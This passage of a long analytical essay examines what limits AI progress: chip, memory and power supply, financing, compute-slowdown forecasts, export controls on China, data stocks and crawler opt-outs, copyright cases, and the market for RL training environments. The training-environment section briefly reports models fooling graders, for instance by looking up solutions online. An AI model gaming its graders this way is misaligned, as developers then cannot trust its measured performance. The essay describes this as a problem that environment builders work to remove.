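An AI chip contains logic dies, which do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply the logic dies with data. Advanced packaging joins the two. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that AI companies planning to expand their compute consistently name chip manufacturing as the bottleneck (CNAS, 2026). Huxiu's *AI“芯片荒”蔓延，或成中美科技角力“最大变量”* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the CNAS report, gives the details. A new advanced factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. TSMC ran its 3-nanometre production lines at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at 100% or more later that year. Customers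 have booked its 2-nanometre capacity until 2028. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that supply might not catch up with demand until 2027.

Chipmakers' caution partly caused the shortage. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. Earlier booms had ended with too many factories and heavy losses, and TSMC's Wei admitted he worried about whether AI demand was real. Because factories take years to build, those decisions still limit supply in 2026, whatever customers are now willing to pay.

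For a while, AI companies could get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers. The Decoder reports that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take a projected 86% in 2027. If total output stayed the same, AI would get about 43% more wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Taking the remaining 14% of output would increase AI's supply by only another 16%, so from 2027 AI will depend almost entirely on new factories for more wafers.

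Memory supply is at least as tight. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each extra stack of HBM displaces a lot of memory for phones and computers. Huxiu reports that some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. According to Epoch AI, all three major HBM suppliers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to last through 2027, while SK Hynix thinks it could last until 2030.

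In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, but about 12% of advanced logic production. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on chip production that year. Packaging has been easier to expand. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, a research note in the newsletter TechSoda, puts the packaging shortfall at roughly 20% of demand in early 2026 and about 10% by the end of the year. Memory was still short, so chips did not become easier to get.

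Rental prices support these accounts. An older chip normally gets cheaper to rent as better ones appear, but CNAS found that an H100 cost more to rent in May 2026 than it had several years earlier. This price rise is stronger evidence of scarcity than statements from executives, since customers were paying the higher price, but it can't show which part of the supply chain caused the scarcity.

### Data centres and power

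Companies need roughly two years to build a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. The record computing power for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but growth may soon slow. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, whereas the past trend would give about 6 million by then.

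Many data centre projects are late. Bryant (2026) reports in a Bloomberg column, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, that half of the large data centres announced for 2026 had not begun construction by October. Developers face shortages of equipment and electricians, slow permits and local opposition, and companies that have never built a data centre are responsible for almost half of planned US capacity. Announced capacity is therefore poor evidence of future compute. Satellite images of construction are much better evidence, and Epoch AI uses them to track the largest sites.

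Power adds further delays, because developers must wait for grid connections and gas turbines. The bank Morgan Stanley thinks the industry is making more chips than it has room to install. It expects US data centres to be short of about a third of the electricity they would need through 2028 to run all the chips it expects manufacturers to sell.

Morgan Stanley and CNAS can both be right, although they seem to disagree, because CNAS describes what limited companies in the spring of 2026, whereas Morgan Stanley compares planned chips with planned power over several years. C. C. Wei's 2026 statement that the shortage was of wafers, not power, also seems to conflict with Morgan Stanley's comparison. CNAS also notes that the tightest constraint differs between companies. Some labs may have contracts for chips but no building to put them in, while others have an empty building and no chips.

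A shortage of power doesn't stop compute from growing, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Nvidia claims its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell. Bryant points out that operators can replace old chips in existing buildings, but this raises spending on chips and increases demand on chip factories.

### Whether money has become the limit

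The tightest constraint has changed several times. Packaging and memory limited chip production in 2025, while power for data centres was the main obstacle to running chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Huxiu. In 2026 attention returned to the supply of chips, especially logic and memory. That October, Hoffman (2026) reported in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* that lenders were increasingly fearful and exasperated. Two weeks later, Ma (2026) asked in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* whether there was enough capital for everyone's plans.

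The large cloud companies used to pay for data centres mainly out of their own earnings, but their planned spending is now too large for that. *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Goldman Sachs expects these companies to invest $1.2 trillion in 2027 but bring in only $1.1 trillion from their operations. They would have to borrow more than $400 billion.

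Borrowing has also become more expensive. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on the safest data-centre bonds rose from less than 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7% in November. Weaker borrowers pay far more. In October, yields on some bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose above 15%. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, called capital the biggest constraint.

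Parekh (2026) reports in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that worldwide AI borrowing fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. However, a Goldman Sachs trader quoted by 龙 described September's bond sales by cloud and chip companies as enormous. The two accounts probably cover different borrowers, so the decline may reflect how analysts count AI debt as much as how lenders are behaving.

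Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) makes the case against a financing limit, but it dates from August, before the worst of this news. It examined Anthropic's $50 billion infrastructure plan, announced in November 2025, when the company's revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres, lending to separate companies that own the equipment or buildings and lease them out. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres.

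Such guarantees lower borrowing costs. The main part of the guaranteed chip debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

That conclusion is convincing for a fast-growing lab with rich suppliers, but it depends on those suppliers being able to keep giving guarantees. Much of the debt also dates from early 2026, when lenders were more willing to lend. The autumn figures are good evidence that borrowing now costs more and that weak borrowers may not get loans. They don't yet show that a leading lab has received fewer chips for lack of money. Any such effect probably wouldn't appear until 2027 or later, because many sites under construction already have their loans.

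Finance can also change faster than the other constraints. A chip factory takes much longer than a month to build, but lenders can return within weeks if AI revenue rises quickly, or withdraw just as fast if it disappoints.

### What slower compute growth would do

Compute per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so for new computing capacity to grow fourfold a year, spending must grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. If spending stayed flat, each year's new chips would still provide about 1.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

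Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that a lab's training compute grows as fast as the supply of new chips. If compute quadruples each year, effective compute grows 12-fold (3 × 4). If compute only doubles, effective compute grows sixfold, which on a logarithmic scale is about 28% less progress each year (ln 6 / ln 12 ≈ 0.72). A thousandfold gain in effective compute would then take 3.9 years instead of 2.8.

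The loss is greater if finding better algorithms also takes compute. In the last column of this table, the logarithm of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency falls in proportion to that of compute:

| Yearly growth in chip spending | in compute | in effective compute, if algorithms keep tripling | in effective compute, if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 12-fold | 12-fold |
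| 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 6-fold | 3.5-fold |
| None | 1.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 2.0-fold |

Progress on a logarithmic scale is half as fast now that compute grows twofold instead of fourfold, and a thousandfold gain takes 5.6 years.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive the second case from a growth model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a paper co-written with METR. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

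Whitfill and colleagues' model uses the research equation with experiment compute as the only input. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency then equals *r* times the growth rate of experiment compute, where *r* is the returns to research effort. If training compute and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth rate halves the growth rate of effective compute. The time horizon has grown steadily alongside compute, so they infer that its growth rate would halve too.

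Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share algorithms but differ in training compute. Over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, each tenfold increase went with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but it levelled off somewhat at the top. They do not consider the test decisive because it covered only two families.

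OpenAI's spending forecast has compute growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that forecast, the model projects that AI able to complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, one-month tasks would come seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, delays get longer, and one-week tasks at a 50% success rate would come seven years late instead of two.

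These delays depend on the assumption that more research labour can't make up for slower growth in compute. That assumption rules out a software-driven explosion, so the forecast can't be evidence against one. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But this calculation uses the past growth of OpenAI's staff and doesn't consider a sudden surplus of AI researchers.

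Recent progress also fits poorly with the idea that progress is strictly proportional to compute. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. OpenAI's compute grew at about the same rate in 2024 and 2025, so faster growth in compute is not an obvious explanation. A new training method evidently raised the pace, and another could offset slower growth in chip supply, at least for a time. In a METR note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two of the paper's co-authors list training compute and experiments among the possible bottlenecks, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

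### Chinese labs under export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it later extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment. These restrictions are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on the effect of compute, because Chinese labs have skilled researchers and access to published methods but fewer good chips.

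Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half of Huawei's chips use slower memory instead, and about a third depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could remain at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). This is well under a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power. The site comparison in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a similar result.

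Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than one might expect from these figures. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what the best closed models had achieved six to seven months earlier. If frontier effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a lag of six and a half months corresponds to a gap of about 3.8-fold (12<sup>0.54</sup>). At that rate, a 25-fold gap would mean a lag of more than 15 months.

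Chinese researchers nevertheless describe compute as a serious constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations in January 2026. That month Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while serving customers took most of Qwen's resources. Researchers have an interest in asking for more chips, but Lin's description fits the idea that a compute shortage hurts experiments first.

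Several things make the comparison hard to interpret:

- Chinese companies can rent advanced chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that US rules set no customer limits on remote access, and that nobody publishes how much China uses. The gap in compute between labs may therefore be much smaller than the gap in chip production.
- A lab that follows can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. Its short lag shows that it can reach a known capability cheaply, but not that it could have led with the same chips.
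- Chinese chips also have worse software. Epoch AI describes it as unstable and poorly documented, so part of the disadvantage comes from engineering time and not from a lack of computing power.
- The restrictions keep changing. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

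China's total stock of compute is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without better information from cloud providers. Claims from Chinese companies are also hard to check. For example, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as it claims.

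The lag in benchmark scores also doesn't measure everything compute provides, since running a good model for a whole country takes far more chips than training it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would still matter for using AI throughout the economy.

The export controls are therefore good evidence that limited access to chips doesn't keep a lab years behind, but weak evidence about a software-driven intelligence explosion. Chinese labs have always had more advanced labs to learn from, whereas if every lab had a fixed stock of chips, none could copy the results of a better-supplied rival.

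### Why cheaper AI helps use more than frontier training

While chips became scarcer, using AI at a given level of capability became much cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and performance level.

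Price cuts can come from lower profit margins or better technology, but physical capacity has also improved. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work. A company that only wants to keep using today's capabilities needs fewer chips every year.

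A frontier lab benefits less because it is trying to reach capabilities that no model yet has. Some of the savings come from distillation, which requires an existing stronger model. Better algorithms make a frontier training run more effective, but labs have used the gain to build more capable models rather than to spend less. The cost of frontier training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

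More efficient inference can still free some chips for research. Suppose a lab uses half of its research chips to run AI researchers and half for their experiments. If the compute needed to run the same AI researchers falls 13-fold, they need only about 4% of the chips, leaving 96% for experiments. This nearly doubles the number of experiments, but further efficiency gains can free at most the remaining 4%. If the lab instead switches to better AI researchers that need more compute, or runs many more of them, it may free no chips.

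## Data access: evidence from law, contracts and fieldwork

More chips are of limited use in a main training run if a lab has no new data to train on. Data can run short in three ways. They may not exist, because nobody has written the text or recorded the work. They may exist, but a website, a copyright owner or a privacy law may forbid their use. Or a lab may have permission and still spend months getting the data out of paper forms and factory machines.

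### How much public text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) compared the stock of public text written by people with the amount that language models train on. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. A token is about four bytes, so the pages contain roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

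Villalobos and colleagues think that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. A model can also learn from the same text several times, which has the same effect as making the stock three to five times larger. If 20% is usable and repetition multiplies its value by four, 510 trillion raw tokens are equivalent to about 410 trillion usable tokens seen once. The published estimate of this effective stock is about 300 trillion, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

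The largest known training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and dataset sizes had grown 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of such growth would bring them to about 330 trillion. A second projection starts from compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best number of training tokens, *D*, grows with the square root of training compute, *C*:

*D* = √(20*C*/6)

A run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> calculations would therefore need about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues combined the two projections and expected models to use up the stock in 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032.

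The stock of text runs out sooner if labs train smaller models on more text, which many do because small models are cheaper to run. The stock lasts until 2027 at five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, but would have run out in 2025 at a hundred times the usual number.

In the 2022 version of the forecast, high-quality text ran out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock five times as large. They also found that models can train on the same text more than once, which increased the estimate by another factor of two to five. Together, these findings moved the forecast shortage back four years, so the present date could move again.

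Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, still cites the range of 2026 to 2032, but adds that leading researchers say the good text has already run out. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their datasets. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the estimated stock. That estimate counts repeated passes over the same text and includes pages that a lab may never have collected, so Moonshot didn't necessarily have twenty times as much text available.

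### What labs can do when text runs short

After the text ran out, a lab could still make progress by training larger models on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this can bring at most the same benefit as a further hundredfold increase in compute with enough data. With compute growing fivefold a year, that is about three years of normal growth, but the lab would have to increase its compute by much more than a hundredfold to get the full benefit.

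The estimate of 300 trillion already includes repetition, so repeating text helps less than it may seem. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments in which training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text, but the gains shrank quickly after that.

Better training methods might stretch the data further. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that web text grows by only 3% a year while the compute spent on main training runs quadruples. Its experiments put no limit on compute but restricted training text to 200 million tokens. The standard recipe would have needed about five times as much text to match the best one, which relied partly on a much stronger penalty on large weights. A fivefold gain at the frontier would postpone the shortage by nearly two years if datasets kept growing at their past rate. But 200 million tokens is less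 than a millionth of the estimated stock of text, and nobody has shown that the gain would hold at that scale.

Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social media hold far more text, roughly two quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would seriously violate privacy and would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast.

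### Websites that shut out AI crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask all crawlers, or particular ones such as OpenAI's GPTBot, to stay away. The file does not block crawlers that ignore it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets. It counted text as restricted if its site completely shut out at least one crawler run by an AI developer or web archive. The restricted share of tokens in the three datasets rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% within a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

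Many more sites set restrictions in their terms of service. These covered 45–55% of the tokens, but most crawlers ignore them because they can't interpret legal prose. If all tokens are equally useful and demand grows 2.4-fold a year, losing 7% of the stock would bring the forecast shortage forward by roughly one month, and losing 45% by roughly eight months.

The restrictions affect some labs more than others. In the largest sources of one dataset, sites had closed 25.9% of the text to OpenAI, 13.3% to Anthropic and 9.8% to Google's AI crawler. The increase in restricted text is therefore larger than the amount any one developer lost.

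More recent studies find large differences between kinds of websites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most popular sites, and *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compares publishers with retailers. For *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), Lawenda crawled 3.4 million ordinary sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

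| Websites | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top million worldwide, 2025 | Sites that fully block GPTBot | 10.6% |
| 500 largest news publishers | Sites that block AI crawlers | Just under 60% |
| Largest retailers | Sites that block AI crawlers | Under 10% |
| Five European countries, October 2026 | Sites that opt out of AI training | 0.7% (Germany) to 3.8% (Czech Republic) |

Lawenda's figures are low partly because the lists of sites come from Common Crawl, a public web archive, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. A random sample from the Slovak domain registry showed that such a list misses about a third of the opt-outs.

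Lawenda also found that many website owners had not chosen to opt out themselves. Default settings of shop platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones. When a company opts its customers out by default, 60–95% of its sites stay opted out, but at most 2.1% opt out when owners have to switch the setting on themselves. A few large platforms could therefore close or reopen much of a country's web to AI developers by changing one setting. These opt-outs have legal force in the European Union, where the law permits mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form, and AI developers must respect the opt-out.

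*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that about a quarter of reputable news sites seem to actively block Anthropic's crawler, rather than just asking it to stay away. Text can still reach a developer by another route, for example when a chatbot fetches a page for a user and the conversation later becomes training data.

### Court rulings, settlements and licences

American courts have so far been more critical of how labs obtained books than of training on them. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training language models on books and scanning books the company had bought were both fair use, which needs no permission. The judge also ruled that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement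 covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, but mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Earlier that year a court had rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to build its search tool. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. These decisions came from lower courts and depended on different facts, so they left developers with a lot of legal risk.

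The $3,000 per book was the price of settling piracy claims, not a market price for training data. A typical book has about 100,000 tokens, so the settlement works out at three cents a token. At that rate, the text for Kimi K2 would have cost around $465 billion. Buying and scanning a printed copy costs a tiny fraction of $3,000, and under the *Bartz* ruling a lab may then train on it. The settlement was expensive, but at about 3% of the $50 billion that Anthropic planned to spend on infrastructure, it was too small to stop the company from training models.

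Labs also buy licences. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp lets it use current and archived articles and display them in answers, for a reported $250 million or more over five years. In May 2025 the New York Times licensed its content to Amazon, which may train models on it and show extracts in products such as Alexa. The Wall Street Journal reported a price of $20–25 million a year. Large labs can easily pay this much for a few major publishers, but a university or a small company may not be able to.

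### Whether restrictions have slowed any model

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on web data with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The difference in general knowledge was close to zero, but models trained without the major publishers did worse in biomedicine. This is probably because many websites repeat general facts, while a few publishers hold much of the detailed medical literature.

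The test used small models, so it can't show what a frontier lab would lose. It also measured the effect of opt-outs as of early 2025, and more sites may have opted out since. Still, it is better evidence than a count of blocked sites, because a blocked page matters only if its content is hard to find elsewhere.

The open-model project *Apertus* (2025) applied opt-outs retroactively, excluding old pages from its training data if the site had since blocked AI crawlers. It lost more text in English than in other languages but still released a competitive range of models. Most developers are under less pressure to do this, and blocking crawlers today doesn't erase the copies that archives made earlier, so restrictions affect new text more than old text.

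Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the shortage of good web text made AI progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Nobody can measure what progress would have been without the shortage, so this is a judgement. The evidence on data restrictions fits it well. Restrictions have raised costs and probably weakened models in some specialist fields, but no study has linked them to a delay in a frontier model.

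### Getting data out of a company

Much of the data that AI would need for industrial work has never been on the web. Constantin's 2024 essay *The Great Data Integration Schlep* describes what it takes to collect it. Constantin, who worked at Palantir, a company that combines its customers' data, argues that AI will change large companies at the speed of human negotiation and learning.

A software supplier may find it easier to make a multimillion-dollar sale than to get the data it needs to deliver the product. Chipmakers fear industrial espionage and may keep whole factories disconnected from the internet. One company required potential suppliers to spend more than $1 million on a secure room before it would agree to a purchase. Managers may also worry that the new tool will replace them or make their work look bad. At least a third of Palantir's staff worked on installing its software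 at customers' sites, training users and negotiating for access.

Next, someone has to digitise paper and scanned documents. Constantin heard of a major aerospace manufacturer that kept its quality test results as scans of handwritten forms, which nobody could search for trends. Other data never leave the machine that recorded them, so the team running one machine may be unable to see what the next one measured.

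The next step is cleaning the data, which means putting them into a consistent format and working out what they refer to. Two identical columns in a table may be duplicates of one sensor's readings, or they may come from two sensors that gave the same readings because a setting was off that day. An engineer can't tell which from the table alone and has to ask someone who knows the machine.

The last step is to build systems that store the data and make it available for analysis. Setting up business software at a large company often takes a year or more. The effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of data sources, and a supplier has to start almost from the beginning with each new customer.

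Clinical trials have the same problem even though their data are digital from the start. In the discussion of the essay, a software engineer at a clinical research company describes urging customers to restrict every field to standard terms before a trial begins, because not doing so adds thousands of hours of data cleaning at the end. For example, some doctors insist on recording "Investigator Decision" as the reason for stopping a treatment, but the standard term is "Physician Decision". The US drug regulator accepts only data that follow the standard, so someone has to convert the entries by hand.

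Part of this account is probably out of date. Constantin found the chatbots of 2024 slower at cleaning data than ordinary scripts, but today's agents write such scripts. Suppose a one-year project consists of six months of negotiation, four months of cleaning data and two months of building storage. If agents do the cleaning and building ten times faster, the project still takes 6.6 months, more than 90% of which is negotiation.

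Other readers question whether access will remain so difficult. One reports that large companies treat data as their most important asset and are quickly building ways to share it. Another points out that a company can give an AI agent the same access as a human employee, although a bank may want a named person to take responsibility first. An AI that can run its own experiments might not need a company's old records. These objections are strongest for new companies and for work done on computers, but an established factory still has to decide whom to trust with its process data.

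Companies sometimes share data when the benefit is large enough. Stanford HAI gives the example of the drug companies Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda, which agreed to pool data for AI-based drug discovery. More often, according to Forethought, companies see their data as protection against competitors, and AI suppliers win contracts by promising never to train on that data. Forethought expects exclusive agreements to solve this by having an AI learn from one company's data and work only for that company. Each company would keep its advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than from pooled data.

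### Synthetic data and answers that a computer can check

Labs can also have AI write training data, and it can produce plenty. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model that trains repeatedly on its own output can lose the variety of human writing, and the next model learns the mistakes in that output.

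Mixing synthetic with human text avoids the worst of this. Stanford HAI reports that such mixtures can make training five to ten times faster, but do not produce a better final model than human text would. It finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of human text in the main training run. Rewriting good human texts, as Kimi K2's developers did, is a more modest use with clearer benefits. Careful data selection also helps, and some of the measured progress in algorithms may come from better data.

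Synthetic data work best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. An AI can attempt thousands of mathematics problems, a program can discard the wrong solutions, and the next model can train on the rest. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data. In programming, a computer can test code by running it, but tests don't catch every problem. Software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed their tests.

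### The market for training environments

For reinforcement learning, labs need tasks and training environments where the AI can practise them. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a folder of code. Each task has an instruction and a grader, which scores the AI's attempts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI labs and the companies that build environments, and published the results for Epoch AI in January 2026.

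Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, but especially complex software tasks can reach $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks.

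These sums are small compared with spending on chips. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend $19 billion on research compute in 2026, and an estimate that labs use about $2,400 of compute on each task during training. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task would make little sense if the task turned out to be bad and the compute was wasted.

A task must also have the right difficulty. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model can't learn which approach works better. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the lab may replace the task with a harder one, so labs keep needing new tasks as their models improve.

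The interviewees worried most about graders that a model can fool. A model may look up the solution online, or find the corrected code in a later version of the same project. Builders need many rounds of testing to remove these loopholes. One founder said that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while increasing output, and that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

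Others say the experts themselves are scarce. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for frontier labs, says that tasks for training models to resist malicious instructions require top security testers, who are limited in number. The two accounts are compatible if spreadsheet and ordinary programming tasks need common skills and security tasks need rare ones. In both cases money buys more tasks, but the number of skilled people limits how fast the supply of good tasks can grow. Most of these sources sell environments and benefit if labs think environments are scarce.

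### Where feedback stays slow

Automatic grading is much harder outside mathematics and code. Chan and colleagues expect advances in fields such as biology to depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. A hundred rounds of trial and error, each building on the last, would take an AI less than two hours if a computer checked each result in a minute, but almost two years if each round were a week-long experiment with living cells.

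Robots can help with some of this. Constantin thought in 2024 that AI could soon run biology experiments that involve only moving liquids and photographing the results, but expected automating the full range of laboratory chemistry to take much longer. Even a perfect laboratory can't speed up processes in the human body, and Transformer notes that it might take 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

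These delays limit what AI can do for medicine more directly than they limit AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helps, at least in small experiments. Tom Reed, a researcher quoted by Transformer, objects that AI research also requires skills with few written records, such as choosing good questions, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computer clusters. Forethought accepts that a lack of data on these skills could delay the full automation of AI research.

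### Learning beyond human examples

If AI becomes better at research than people, human examples lose much of their value. Forethought describes two problems this would cause. Developers now improve their data partly by collecting the work of better human experts, but once AI surpasses those experts, it would have to create better examples from scratch. AI would also have less material to learn from about its own inventions than about older ones. Today's models have learned about the transformer from millions of articles and programs, but a newly invented method would come with only a few AI-written papers.

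Forethought argues that these difficulties would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it, because they would make each step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and progress still accelerates. But the conclusion depends on that proportion staying constant. If the steps were instead lengthened by a factor that started at 1.5 and grew by a third each time, every step would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant proportion but has no data on it, since no AI has yet had to learn a whole field without human examples.

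The two sides also disagree about how much real-world experience AI will need afterwards. Forethought expects AI researchers to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than people do. A thousand workers in each occupation could then record themselves for four months and supply over 300 years of experience. Forethought argues that a learning method can transfer to new fields even when a trained model can't, as AlphaZero's did from chess to Go.

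Reed thinks that the first recordings would prove unsuitable, that developers would need time to learn how to use them, and that such problems could add several years. Self-driving cars support this view, because their developers also used simulated practice but still needed decades, partly for safety reasons. The comparison is imperfect, since those developers used much less efficient learning methods than Forethought has in mind. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible, but not how soon AI researchers would discover it.

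## Putting AI to work in organisations: adoption studies and cases

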